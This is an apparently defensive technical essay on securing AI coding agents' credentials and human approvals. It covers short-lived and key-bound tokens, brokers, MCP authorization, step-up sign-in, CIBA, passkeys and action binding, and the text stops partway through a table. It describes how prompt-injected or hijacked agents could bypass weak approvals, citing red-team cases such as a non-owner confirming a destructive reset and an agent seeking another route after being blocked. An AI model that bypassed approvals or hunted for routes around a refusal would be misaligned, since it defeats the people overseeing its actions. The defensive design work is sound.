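If a thief is equally likely to copy a credential at any moment of its life, the stolen copy will work for half that life on average. That is 45 days for a 90-day key and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute token, which is 8,640 times shorter.

The thief often needs time to find and use what was copied, for example because the credential sits in a log file. If the credential lasts *L* and the thief needs a delay *d* shorter than *L*, the average usable time falls to

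(*L* − *d*)² / 2*L*

After a ten-minute delay, a 15-minute token is still valid in only one case out of three, and the average time left across all cases is 50 seconds. The same delay shortens the 45 days by only ten minutes.

A short-lived credential still needs a cumulative limit, because programs work fast. At ten calls a second, a program can make 4,500 calls in 7.5 minutes.

Cutting the lifetime to one minute would reduce the average to 300 calls, but an eight-hour session would need 480 credentials instead of 32. The averages also depend on the thief copying only one credential. Someone with lasting access to the agent's machine can copy each new credential as it arrives, so expiry offers almost no protection.

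A refresh token can also undo the benefit of short-lived access tokens. A program uses this second credential to get new access tokens without asking the user again, so someone who steals a refresh token that lasts 30 days can keep access for up to 30 days.

### Tokens that need a key

All these figures are for bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The alternative is to bind a token to a private key, so that a copy of the token is useless without the key.

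One method is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449). The runtime creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token's `cnf` (confirmation) field. With each request, the runtime sends a signed proof that contains the method (`htm`), the address (`htu`), the time (`iat`), a unique number (`jti`) and a fingerprint of the token (`ath`). The service checks the signature against the key identified in the token. A thief who intercepts a proof can only repeat a request to the same address for a short time, and the service can prevent this by remembering the unique numbers.

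DPoP does not sign the request body, so someone able to alter traffic in transit could change the amount of a refund without invalidating the proof. Kasselman and colleagues describe a stricter method, HTTP Message Signatures, that can also cover the body.

Mutual TLS ties the token to the connection instead. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the runtime presents one too, and the token contains that certificate's fingerprint. This works well when the runtime connects directly to the service. But many companies place a proxy or load balancer in between, which ends one encrypted connection and opens another, so the service never receives the runtime's certificate.

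Key binding is a strong defence against a copied token, but it doesn't protect against a hijacked agent, because the agent's runtime will sign whatever request the model produces. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents a thief from copying it, though malicious software on the same machine could still use the chip to sign requests.

### Who should hold the credential

Kasselman and colleagues state that the language model must not have access to credentials, because an injected instruction could make the model disclose them. The simplest way to comply is for the runtime to hold the token. The model writes a request to read the logs, and the runtime attaches the token once the request is complete.

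That separation is fragile in a coding agent, which can usually run shell commands. A command that prints the runtime's settings or opens its files would expose the token to the model. To keep the token from the model, the runtime and the agent's commands need to run under separate accounts or in separate containers.

The broker can instead use the secret on the agent's behalf. The agent sends its request to the broker without a credential, and the broker checks it, adds the credential and forwards the request to the service.

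| | The runtime holds a token | The broker uses the secret |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief can copy from the agent | A token that works until it expires | At most, the means to reach the broker |
| What a hijacked agent can do | Anything within the token's scope | Anything the broker's checks allow |
| Control over details such as amounts | Only if the service enforces them | The broker can inspect each request |
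| Older services with permanent passwords | Exposes the password | Keeps the password out of the agent |
| If the broker fails | Work continues until the token expires | Work stops at once |
| Main cost | Secure storage in every runtime | One system that understands every service and holds every secret |

The last row is a serious objection because an attacker who takes over the broker gets the secrets of every service behind it. The company therefore has to protect and maintain the broker as carefully as the production database. A hijacked agent can also use the broker as a confused deputy if the broker forwards every request that comes from the right container. Giving the agent a short-lived token is reasonable for reading logs, where the service can enforce most of the scope and a delay would be annoying. The broker should keep the secret when the service cannot express a narrow enough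 permission, as with the migration, or when it accepts only a permanent password.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many developers will first face these questions when they use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. The protocol's 28 July 2026 revision bases authorization on OAuth.

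The agent's client, the part of the runtime that uses MCP, first sends a request without a token. The tool's server rejects it and points the client to a document that names the right authorization server. The client opens a browser, the user approves access, and the client receives a token, which it attaches to every later request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to name the server the token is for, and requires that server to reject tokens issued for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token on to another service. A server that needs to call a payments provider, for example, must get its own token.

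The July revision tightened several of these checks. For example, a client must not reuse its registration credentials with a different authorization server (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which prevents a malicious server from collecting them.

The protocol still leaves much of a per-session design to whoever deploys it. Authorization is optional. Tools that run on the user's own machine should take their credentials from the environment, which often means a long-lived key in a settings file. Short token lifetimes are recommended but not required, and the standard request carries a bearer token.

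Scopes also tend to grow. If the server does not state which scopes a request needs, the client requests every scope the server lists, though under the specification that list should be minimal. When the agent later needs another permission, the client requests it along with all those it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing a permission mid-task, but a billing agent that moves from reading logs to editing code would keep its access to the logs. OAuth allows an authorization server to grant less than the client requests, so a company that wants permissions to change by stage can enforce this at the authorization server.

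The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so the launcher and the broker must now keep track of which requests belong to the billing fix.

### Passing less authority to a sub-agent

The billing agent may hand part of its work, such as running the tests, to a sub-agent. The easiest method is to give the sub-agent a copy of the billing agent's token, but this would also let the sub-agent read the customer logs, and every service would record the sub-agent's actions as the billing agent's.

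According to Surapani and colleagues, authority in a well-formed system only narrows as it passes from a person to an agent and from that agent to others. The broker can enforce this by giving a sub-agent only the permissions that the parent holds, the subtask needs and company policy allows for that kind of sub-agent, and by setting its credential to expire no later than the parent's. If the parent may read logs, write to its branch and use the test database until 15:00, the test runner might be allowed to read the branch and use the test database until 14:50.

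Token exchange can do this. The request includes the parent's token as the subject and the sub-agent's identity credential as the actor. The new token lists the chain of actors and still names the engineer as the user. Under RFC 8693, services must base their decision on the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only. A service won't detect from the chain alone that a sub-agent has more privileges than its parent did, so the authorization server has to prevent this when it issues the token.

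Tools also pass authority along internally, because a single request may travel through several small programs. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the first program exchange the access token for a transaction token. The transaction token contains the details of that one transaction, such as its amount, and no program can use it to start another transaction. An attacker who finds one in a crash report can't use it to make a larger payment.

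Surapani and colleagues distinguish the flow of authority between agents from the flow of information, and narrowing a credential restricts only the flow of authority. A sub-agent that reads the billing logs may have no right to change anything, but its summary can carry an injected instruction back to a parent agent that can make changes. Narrowing the sub-agent's credential limits what the sub-agent can do with the instruction but leaves the parent as exposed as before.

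### Tying a credential to one signed action

Even a narrow credential usually permits many requests. The Sovereign Execution Broker, a system by He and Yu, issues a credential only to carry out a particular action that a separate admission service has reviewed and signed.

In their running example, an agent proposes to open port 443 in a firewall to a range of internal addresses. The admission service checks the proposal against company policy and signs a certificate containing the operation, its target and its exact parameters. The certificate also records the state of the firewall at the time of review, a validity period, the policy version and a nonce, a value the broker will accept only once.

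The agent then submits its request with the certificate. The broker verifies the signature and compares each parameter of the request with the certificate. It confirms that the certificate is still valid and unrevoked, that the policy has not changed, and that the firewall is still in the state the admission service reviewed. It also rejects the request if any part of the certificate is something that neither the cloud platform nor a proxy can enforce.

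The broker records the nonce as used before obtaining any credential, so if two copies of the request arrive together, only one can succeed. Once these checks are complete, the broker gets a temporary credential, makes the change and signs a record of the outcome. If it crashes and cannot determine whether the change happened, it treats the certificate as used, and the agent has to apply for another.

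The temporary credential can remain valid after the action is finished, because AWS issues such credentials for at least 900 seconds. The nonce prevents the broker from issuing a second credential without cancelling the first. He and Yu rely on the session policy and the proxy to limit what anyone could do with the credential before it expires. They report 60-second tokens on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. It is hard to see how an unmodified cluster could issue these, because Kubernetes normally rejects requests for tokens that last less than ten minutes.

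He and Yu built a prototype and timed it on live AWS and Kubernetes services, with 5,000 trials per configuration. The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change. Checking the firewall's current state took 85.3 milliseconds of the AWS delay, and obtaining the credential took 46.7. The paper elsewhere gives 105.2 milliseconds for the credential, but only the lower figure is consistent with the total. Recording the nonce took 3.2 milliseconds, so protection against repeated requests adds little delay. A person waiting for a firewall change would not notice these delays. Volume is a tighter constraint, since AWS began to refuse credential requests once the broker reached about 240 changes a second.

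He and Yu also injected 1,000 faulty cases in each of nine scenarios, including altered parameters, reused certificates and outdated policies, and the broker rejected all of them. They were testing their own system, though, and most scenarios introduced a fault that they had built a check to catch. So although the tests are good evidence that the checks work as designed, they are weak evidence that an attacker could not bypass them.

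When the broker tolerated no change in the target's state, it rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. Even an edit to a firewall's description could trigger a rejection. A looser comparison would avoid such rejections, but someone has to decide in advance which changes matter.

The design also depends on the cloud platform refusing changes from everyone except the broker and separately controlled emergency accounts. If it does, the broker can guarantee that the action matches its certificate, but not that the action should be taken. If the admission service signs a migration that deletes genuine payments, the broker will check it, obtain a credential and run it.

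## Asking a person for a second factor

A broker can confirm that a migration is the one the company reviewed, but a person must still decide whether to run it. Suppose the billing fix needs a new column in the payments table so that the payments service can recognise a repeated charge. Adding a column requires step-up, so the engineer must authenticate again just before the migration runs.

Multi-factor authentication usually combines something a person knows, such as a password, with something they have, such as a phone, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue that these factors protect an account only if they are independent, meaning that a thief who obtains one is no closer to obtaining the others. A password and a one-time code are nominally two factors, but a person who types both into a fake sign-in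 page gives both to the thief.

The person has to authenticate with proof that the agent can't supply. An agent that authenticates itself twice doesn't provide the same protection, because a program can both store a password and generate one-time codes, which proves only that it holds two secrets.

### A test of independence

To test a method, assume that an attacker controls the agent completely. The attacker then has its memory, its tools, every window it can write to, the machine it runs on and every credential stored there. Kodathala and colleagues count a factor as independent only if this attacker can't do any of the following:

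- read a valid response, or reconstruct one
- forge a response without the person
- answer the request through a channel the agent can use.

| Method | Can the attacker read it? | Can the attacker forge it? | Can the attacker answer the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-time code typed into the chat | Yes | Only with the secret that generates the codes | Yes, by passing the code on |
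| Push notification to a separate phone | No | No | No, unless the agent's machine can also respond to it |
| Passkey on the agent's machine | Not if a security chip holds the key | Not if a security chip holds the key | Possibly, by misusing the person's PIN or fingerprint |
| Passkey on a separate phone | No | No | No |

A "yes" in the chat fails as a second factor because the agent writes the question and anyone who can post in the chat can answer it. *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study cited by Kodathala and colleagues, describes such failures. In one case, someone other than the agent's owner requested a destructive reset, and when the agent asked twice for confirmation, the same person answered both times. In another, two agents rightly distrusted an email but then checked with the owner by messaging the account that might have been compromised.

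Approval buttons in agent software can have the same weakness. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes and found that nine had some form of approval step. They rated all nine as failing the independence test, based on where the approval code runs rather than on attacking it. If the code runs in the same process as the agent, an attacker who controls that process can approve their own requests. An attacker who has only injected text can steer the model's tool calls, but can't press the button unless one of those tools can reach it, as a shell command or a browser tool might.

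A one-time code is harder to guess than "yes", but the engineer reveals it to the agent by typing it into the chat. The agent can then use it for a different request, because the code isn't tied to the one she approved. If the secret that generates the codes is on the agent's machine, for instance in a password manager that the agent can open, the attacker can generate codes without her.

A push notification lets the engineer answer on a phone instead of in the chat. An approval that needs only a tap shows just that someone had the unlocked phone, while a fingerprint check is much better evidence that the engineer answered. The agent can also trigger notifications, and a person who receives many may eventually approve one by mistake.

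A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. The private key stays with the person's device and signs requests, and the service uses the public key to check the signatures. Even if malicious software on the agent's machine can't copy the private key, it can start a signing request and show a convincing window that makes the engineer think she is unlocking her password manager. If the device accepts a PIN typed on the keyboard, the software may record it and use it later.

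A passkey on a separate phone passes the test as long as it stays on that phone. Many phones use a cloud account to copy passkeys to the owner's other devices, which could include the laptop where the agent runs. WebAuthn, the web standard for passkeys, includes a flag that the service can read to check whether a passkey can be backed up this way. The broker can refuse passkeys that can be backed up, but the engineer then needs a second passkey in case she loses the phone.

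### When a service demands a newer sign-in

The migration service is the part of the broker that runs reviewed scripts on the database. It can check that the agent's token permits a migration, but it must also check how recently and how strongly the engineer authenticated. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023; RFC 9470) defines a standard way for a service to require more recent or stronger authentication. In the billing fix, it would work as follows.

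1. The agent's runtime asks the service to run the migration, using a token based on the engineer's sign-in at nine that morning.
2. The service rejects the request and states what it needs:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  acr_values="phone-passkey", max_age="300"
```

3. The runtime opens the authorization server's sign-in page in the engineer's browser and passes on both requirements. `acr_values` lists acceptable kinds of authentication, and `max_age` is the longest acceptable time since she authenticated, in seconds.
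4. The engineer signs in with her phone's passkey. The server issues a new token that records the time in `auth_time` and the kind of authentication in `acr`.
5. The runtime repeats the original request with the new token.
6. The service compares the two fields with its requirements and runs the migration if they match.

The demand passes through the agent's runtime, but a hijacked agent gains nothing by removing it, because the server would then issue a token based on the old sign-in and the service would reject that token too. If the engineer can't authenticate in the required way, the server should return an error instead of a weaker token. Otherwise the runtime could keep receiving tokens that the service won't accept.

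The label `phone-passkey` has no universal meaning. Bertocci and Campbell leave the "levels" of authentication to each service and authorization server, so the company has to define the label and make sure its server enforces it.

A successful exchange proves that the engineer authenticated in an accepted way within the past five minutes, but not that she agreed to the migration. The sign-in page may look the same as it did that morning, and she may assume her session has timed out. The new token also goes to the agent's runtime, where it works for anything within its scope until it expires.

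Bertocci and Campbell also point out that a malicious service can abuse the mechanism to trigger prompts. The authorization server therefore needs its own limit on how often it prompts a person.

### Sending the request to the person's phone

RFC 9470 normally relies on the person being at a browser, but an agent may finish its tests while the engineer is at lunch. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol, usually called CIBA, for contacting her directly. OpenID Connect is a sign-in layer on top of OAuth. CIBA's original uses include a bank teller authenticating a customer at the counter and a shopper approving a payment by phone.

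The client is the program that requests authentication. For the migration, the client should be the broker, not the agent's runtime, because the client writes part of the request and receives the resulting token.

1. The broker proves its own identity to the company's sign-in server and sends a request containing, among other fields:

```
scope=openid payments:migrate
login_hint=engineer-17
acr_values=phone-passkey
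binding_message=K7Q4
requested_expiry=300
```

2. The server replies immediately with `auth_req_id`, an identifier for the request, and `expires_in`, the number of seconds before it lapses.
3. The server contacts the engineer's phone. She authenticates there, then approves or refuses.
4. The broker collects the result. In poll mode, it keeps asking the server, which answers `authorization_pending` until she decides. In ping mode, the server notifies the broker that a result is ready. In push mode, the server sends the tokens themselves.
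5. If she approved, the broker receives a token, and it can't redeem the same `auth_req_id` again. If she refused, it receives `access_denied`.

The `binding_message` helps a person confirm that two devices are showing the same request. For example, a shopper can check that the payment terminal and the phone both show K7Q4. When an agent works unattended, there may be no other screen to compare, so the code does little to help the engineer identify the request she is approving. The message is also a poor place to describe a migration, because the specification recommends keeping it short and using plain characters. The broker can instead send the details in a structured field of the kind Rich Authorization Requests defines.

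CIBA also has an optional `user_code`, a secret that the person gives the client to permit a request, so that strangers who know her phone number can't send her prompts. In an agent's chat, however, it would have the same weakness as a one-time code. Under the specification, clients should not store it, but a hijacked agent could keep it and reuse it.

Once the exchange is complete, the sign-in server has established that the engineer authenticated and approved a request from the broker, but only the server has first-hand evidence of this. As Kodathala and colleagues note, CIBA gives the client a token, not the person's own signature over the details, so anyone who later doubts the approval must trust the server's records. The strength of the proof also depends on how the server authenticated her, which the specification leaves to the server.

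### Signing with a passkey

WebAuthn can supply the signature that CIBA lacks. The engineer has already registered her phone, so the broker holds her public key. The exchange starts when the migration is ready and has five steps.

1. The broker creates a challenge, a value it has never used before, and serves an approval page directly to her phone.
2. The page asks the phone for a signature. The phone's browser adds the page's origin, which is the web address that served it.
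3. The phone checks her fingerprint, face or PIN.
4. The phone signs a record that includes a flag for this check, along with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the data containing the challenge and the origin.
5. The broker verifies the signature with her public key. It also confirms that the challenge is the one it issued, that the origin is its own, and that the phone checked her identity.

A page that imitates the broker can't collect a useful signature, because the browser puts that page's address in the signed data. An attacker who records one exchange can't reuse it, because the next challenge will be different. The public key lets anyone verify the signature but not produce another.

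WebAuthn cannot prove what the engineer saw. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, the device signs the challenge without displaying it, so she has to trust the page's description of the action. If the challenge is only a random number, her signature proves that she was present but does not show that she approved the migration. The broker can tie her approval to the migration by deriving the challenge from it.

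A company can use all three protocols together. RFC 9470 can carry the service's demand, CIBA can deliver the request to the phone, and WebAuthn can provide the proof. The broker may not need the first two if it controls both the migration service and the approval page.

### Step-up in the Model Context Protocol

For developers who connect the migration service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the specification's "Step-Up Authorization Flow" requests more permissions but does not require a fresh authentication. In the July 2026 revision, a server that receives a token with too little scope should return a `403` error naming the scopes the operation needs. The client then requests a token with broader scope and retries. The specification recommends that the server name all the missing scopes at once, so that one operation doesn't cause several rounds of consent, and that the client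 limit its retries.

| | MCP scope challenge | RFC 9470 challenge |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP status | `403 Forbidden` | `401 Unauthorized` |
| Error | `insufficient_scope` | `insufficient_user_authentication` |
| What the service asks for | Particular scopes | A kind of authentication, a maximum age, or both |
| What the client returns with | A token with more permissions | A token from an acceptable authentication |

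WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) explains why confusing the two is dangerous. WorkOS sells sign-in software, but anyone can check its reading against the specification, which does not list RFC 9470 among its standards. In its example, a user grants an agent permission to delete a production database, and the agent uses it three hours later. The token is valid and its scope is sufficient, so the protocol gives the server no standard way to make the user confirm she is present first. If the server sends a scope challenge instead, the agent may gain more privileges while nobody is watching it.

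MCP has a way to send users to a page where they can authenticate again. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two ways for a server to request input from a user during a tool call. In form mode, the answer passes through the client, while in URL mode, the client opens a web page where the user interacts with the server. The specification prohibits form mode for passwords, keys and payment credentials. According to Model Context Protocol's proposal for URL mode, servers previously had to resort to practices such as asking for API keys in ordinary forms. The Agent Client Protocol, another standard for agent software, has adopted the same two modes.

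For the migration, URL mode would work like this:

1. The client calls the migration tool.
2. The server replies that it needs input, and includes the address of its approval page and `requestState`, a value that identifies the pending request.
3. The client shows the engineer the page's domain and asks whether to open it.
4. If she agrees, the client opens the page and calls the tool again with the answer `accept` and the same `requestState`.
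5. On the page, the engineer reviews the migration and authenticates with her passkey.
6. The server checks its own record of that authentication and only then runs the migration.

The `accept` in the fourth step means only that the user consented to open the page, and the client can send it before she has done anything there. If the server ran the migration on receiving `accept`, it would be trusting a message that a hijacked agent's runtime can produce.

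The server must also verify who opened the page. WorkOS quotes this requirement from the specification and describes the attack it prevents, where one user starts a request and tricks another into completing it. A hijacked agent could send its approval link to a second engineer, who might assume it was for her own work. The server can prevent this by comparing the user named in the agent's token with the person signed in on the page. For the same reason, the link must not sign anyone in.

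A server must not use URL mode in place of MCP's normal authorization, and WorkOS cautions that the specification does not clearly distinguish confirming an already authorised user's action from authorising the user. The page also opens in a browser that may be on the agent's own machine. The engineer can scan a code and sign with her phone, but the phone will usually show only the website's name, so she has to read the migration on the laptop's screen, where malicious software could alter it. Opening the whole approval page on the phone avoids this.

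### Enrolling the first passkey

All of this assumes that the broker has the right public key for the engineer. If she has never registered one, an attacker may be able to register a passkey in her name and use it to approve the agent's requests. Kodathala and colleagues call this enrolment squatting. The broker's signature check would not catch it, because the attacker's signatures would match the registered key.

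They also checked their own approval system in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a model of a protocol. The main guarantees held when the model's assumptions included secure enrolment. Without that assumption, Tamarin found attacks on four of them, including the guarantee that the engineer's own device had signed the action.

Their system accepts a person's first passkey only with a one-time token sent to her outside the agent's channels. Email may be a poor way to deliver the token, because many agents can read their owner's mail. The billing engineer might enrol as follows.

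1. An administrator confirms her identity in person, or on a call to a number already in the personnel records.
2. The administrator gives her a code that works once and expires within minutes.
3. She opens the enrolment page on her phone, enters the code and creates the passkey.
4. The broker records who enrolled the key and when, and notifies her through a channel the agent can't write to.

She should enrol a spare key at the same time, such as a hardware security key kept in a locked drawer. Adding a device later should require a passkey she already has. If she loses every key, the company has to repeat the original identity check, because a help desk that resets passkeys after a persuasive phone call would give an attacker an easier route than breaking WebAuthn. The broker must reject enrolment requests made with an agent's identity or token.

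### When nobody answers

If the agent finishes its tests at two in the morning, the engineer is probably asleep. In CIBA, the request expires after the time the server set, and the client either receives `expired_token` or lets the request lapse. The broker must then fail closed and leave the migration undone. If it treated silence as consent, an attacker could get a request approved by sending it when she was unlikely to see it.

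An authentication prompt should usually last only a few minutes, because the person needs to connect it with what is happening. A request for approval may have to wait much longer. The broker can therefore store the migration script and the request overnight, then create a new prompt when the engineer opens the request in the morning. Because the broker will run the script, the agent can end its session and give up its access to the logs and the code. Before running the migration, the broker has to check again that the database is in the state the script requires.

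An urgent repair may need approval from someone other than the usual approver. In Biometric Update, Vuppala suggests offering a backup approver if company policy names one, and checking before the change that whoever approved it still has authority over the resource. The backup also needs a passkey enrolled in advance. The agent must not choose the backup, or an attacker could send the request to whoever is most likely to approve it.

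Refusal should have a different effect from silence. MCP distinguishes `decline`, when the user says no, from `cancel`, when she closes the window without deciding. A server can reasonably ask again after a cancellation. After a refusal, the broker should block the same migration until a person reopens it, so that the agent can't keep asking until she gives in. The agent's other permissions should stay the same, since an agent that meets an obstacle may look for another route, as the PocketOS agent did.

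### How long a step-up should count

A recently issued token can be based on an old authentication. If the engineer signs in at nine in the morning and the agent renews its token every 15 minutes, the token it holds at five in the afternoon may be one minute old, but its `auth_time` will still be nine o'clock. Bertocci and Campbell specify that renewal does not change this value. Checking only the token's expiry therefore doesn't show whether the engineer is still present.

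The sample token in their standard illustrates the difference. It was issued two seconds after authentication and lasts for 2,800 seconds, or more than 46 minutes. A service that required authentication within the past five seconds would accept it for only three seconds, but it would remain valid for ordinary requests until it expired.

Websites often ask for a password before a sensitive change and then don't ask again for several minutes. WorkOS argues that this works poorly for agents, because their sessions can last for days, run unattended and resume after a pause. An agent can also make thousands of calls in those few minutes, and an instruction injected during that time could make it take any action for which the service accepts the person's authentication.

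For the production migration, the step-up should therefore count for one execution. The five-minute limit then applies only to the time between her authentication and the start of the migration. The broker shouldn't interrupt a 40-minute migration for another sign-in, because stopping partway could leave the table in a worse state.

The engineer should read the script before she authenticates. If she authenticates first and reads for ten minutes, the five-minute limit will have passed by the time she decides. Worse, she will have authenticated before she knew what she was approving. The passkey request should therefore come after the description of the action, at the end of the approval page.

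A longer period can be reasonable for actions that are easy to undo. If the company required step-up for merging code into a test branch, one authentication might cover merges for 15 minutes. The runtime should then keep two tokens, as Bertocci and Campbell suggest for services that sometimes require a stronger sign-in. It would use the newer token only for merging and the older one for routine calls, so that the newer token's short time limit doesn't cause prompts during routine calls.

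### A phone or a prompt on the same machine

If approval requires a separate phone, the company has to enrol every approver, replace lost devices and build a page that makes a database migration readable on a small screen. A confirmation window on the engineer's computer is cheaper and quicker, but trusted software has to generate its contents from the actual request.

Kodathala and colleagues compared the two designs using the same approval card. One version showed it on a phone and required a passkey signature, while the other showed it on the agent's machine and required no signature. They tested both with scripted attacks and with 609 pairs from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, each combining a user task with an injected attack. Simulated approvers made the decisions.

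The second device itself made no measurable difference. The two versions' results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons on the scripted attacks and in every comparison on AgentDojo. The three exceptions occurred because only the phone version offered to approve similar actions in future.

This result shows that a well-made local prompt can stop the same attacks as a phone if the machine is trustworthy and the agent can't tamper with the prompt, but it doesn't show how often those conditions hold. None of the attacks took over the machine's display, which is the main danger that a phone protects against. The experiments also included no human approvers, so they didn't test whether a separate device makes people more careful or only more annoyed.

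The condition is hard to meet if a coding agent runs under the engineer's own account on her laptop. Its shell commands may be able to change the program that displays the prompt, or control the mouse. The company can run the agent in a container that has no access to her desktop, but then the prompt can be trusted only while that isolation holds. A prompt on her phone would still show the true request if the isolation failed.

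The phone adds much less if the agent runs on a company server. The engineer's laptop is then already a separate device, and a passkey on it can pass the independence test as long as the agent has no tool that reaches the laptop. An agent that controls her browser through an extension has such a tool, even if its model runs in a data centre.

The other argument for a passkey is the record it leaves. Suppose the migration damages the payments table and the engineer denies having approved it. An ordinary log shows what the broker recorded, and someone who controls the broker may be able to change it. If the engineer's passkey signed the migration, an auditor can use her public key to verify that her device approved it. Kodathala and colleagues read the interfaces of the ten agent runtimes and found none that produced such a record. The auditor also needs reliable evidence that the key belonged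 to the engineer, so the company has to keep the enrolment record.

A hardware security key plugged into the laptop can produce a signature without a phone. Many keys sign only after a person touches them, which software can't do. But the engineer still reads the request on the laptop, where malicious software could show her one migration while she signs another.

For the new column, a local prompt with a security key is a reasonable choice if the agent runs in isolation. If the agent shares the engineer's machine, a phone is better, and using one for an occasional production migration takes perhaps a minute once the company has enrolled its engineers' phones. If the migration will delete payments, the company should require the phone in either case, because a backup could not fully undo a mistake and an auditor may later ask who agreed to the migration.

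## Tying the approval to the action that runs

A passkey signature proves that the engineer approved something, but the broker also has to verify that she approved this migration. Regulators faced the same problem with online payments. Under the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the payer must see the amount and the payee while authenticating. Changing either one invalidates the resulting code, as Kodathala and colleagues explain. With this requirement, which banks call dynamic linking, a thief who intercepts the code for a €40 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €4,000 somewhere else.

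Action binding extends payment binding to agents by tying an approval to the exact operation and arguments that will run. This takes more work than binding a payment, because the amount and the payee cover most of what a payer cares about, while the effect of a database migration depends on the script, the database and the state of the table. In four of the eight agent runtimes whose binding Kodathala and colleagues could measure, the action that ran could differ from the one the person had approved.

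### A bound approval for the migration

Suppose the agent has written a script called `add_retry_key.sql`, which contains one command:

```
ALTER TABLE payments ADD COLUMN retry_key text;
```

The broker can get a bound approval for it in six steps.

1. It puts the request into a standard form. It replaces the file's name with a hash of the file's contents, since someone could change the contents and keep the name. It also adds the table's schema version, a number that rises whenever the table's structure changes.
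2. It hashes the whole record, so the result depends on every argument.
3. It writes a description of the migration from that record and shows it on the engineer's phone.
4. If she approves, her passkey signs a challenge derived from the hash.
5. Just before running the migration, the broker hashes what it is about to run and checks the result against the signature.
6. It marks the approval as used and runs the migration.

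The record might look like this, on a single line and with the hash in full:

```
{"database":"billing-production","operation":"run_migration",
"schema_version":41,"script_sha256":"7c1e...","session":"ticket-4821"}
```

If the agent adds a second command to the script after approval, the script's hash changes. This changes the record's hash, so the signature no longer matches and the broker does not run the script. The agent's explanation of the migration is not in the record, so it has no effect on what the approval permits.

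The standard form matters because two programs can write the same record with its fields in different orders, which would give different hashes. Kodathala and colleagues use RFC 8785, a published standard that fixes field order, spacing and number format.

It is more dangerous if two different requests produce the same text. If the broker joined names with underscores, the table `payments` in the database `billing_test` and the table `test_payments` in the database `billing` would both become `billing_test_payments`, so an approval for one would cover the other. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SUDP* that a strong hash function doesn't prevent this, because its input is the same for both requests.

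Kodathala and colleagues built and tested a gateway that stores the request when it asks for approval and later runs only the stored copy, so the agent can't change the arguments after that. In their scripted trials, the gateway stopped every attempt to change or repeat an approved action, while approvals that weren't tied to an action allowed all of them.

### What the engineer sees

A person can't read a hash, so the engineer relies on the description beside it. If the agent writes that description, her signature may be bound perfectly to an action she has misunderstood. Trusted code should write it instead, from the same record that the broker hashes:

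```
Run a migration on billing-production

  ALTER TABLE payments ADD COLUMN retry_key text;

Schema version: 41
Requested for: ticket-4821

Agent's explanation (not checked):
  "Lets us recognise retried charges."
```

Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for such a card. Everything on it must come from the record, except one area marked as the agent's untrusted explanation, and two different records must never produce the same card. The second condition is easy to break by accident. If the page cuts off a long script after 20 lines, two scripts that differ only in line 21 look identical.

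They also measured the benefit with simulated approvers who compared the card with the task. Misleading descriptions succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the text and 3% when trusted code did. The simulated approvers always made the comparison, though, and an engineer reviewing a 2,000-line migration may not. Binding ensures that the broker runs only the text she signed, even if she hasn't read it.

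A company may later need to prove what the approver saw. Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, the documentation of a small software project, describes a card that shows the action, the agent's stated reasoning, the likely impact and how to undo it. The software hashes the complete card and adds it to an audit log. A secret key protects the log, so the log is proof only to people who trust whoever holds the key.

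### Using an approval once

Running the column migration twice would do little harm, because the second attempt would fail with an error that the column already exists. But if an approval for a $200 refund stays valid after the payment, the agent can send the same request repeatedly, and the hash will match every time.

Each approval needs an expiry time and a single-use nonce. In an example from UT Austin course slides, the approval record holds a hash of the intended action, the approver's identity, the time of issue, an expiry 15 minutes later and a nonce. Before acting, the program checks that the approval hasn't expired, compares the hash with that of the action it is about to run, and marks the nonce as used.

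The broker must check the nonce and mark it in one indivisible step, so that two simultaneous copies of a request can't both pass. A database can do this with a single command:

```
UPDATE approvals SET used = true
WHERE id = 'a-731' AND used = false AND expires_at > now();
```

This changes one row for the first request and no rows for the second, and the broker proceeds only if a row changed.

If the broker crashes after marking the approval as used but before running the migration, the engineer has to approve the migration again. Running the migration first is worse, because a crash could then leave a usable approval for a migration that has already run. If the approvals are in the same PostgreSQL database as the payments table, the broker can avoid both problems by putting the `UPDATE` and the migration in one transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does.

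All copies of the broker must share the list of used approvals. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's IETF draft with no official standing, describes approvals bound to one exact action and signed with a key the system's operator doesn't hold. An earlier version also requires the one-use limit to hold globally, so an approval used in one data centre can't be reused in another.

These checks also have to run on every route to the action. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for a web publishing system, describes two faults in the system's approval code. Only one interface checked that the content was still what the person had reviewed, and a destructive action could run even when the system had failed to record who approved it. A broker that runs the checks itself just before acting doesn't depend on each interface to repeat them.

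### The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol

In the design so far, the broker always has the database password but uses it only after a valid approval. A fault in the broker's checks, or theft of its storage, could expose the password without anyone's consent. The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), proposed by Yu and colleagues, encrypts the password so that the broker can't decrypt it until the engineer's passkey supplies part of the key.

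The protocol has three parties. The requester is the agent, the authorizer is the engineer, and the custodian is the broker, which stores the secrets and uses them. The agent proposes an operation with these fields:

| Part | Field | Value for the migration |
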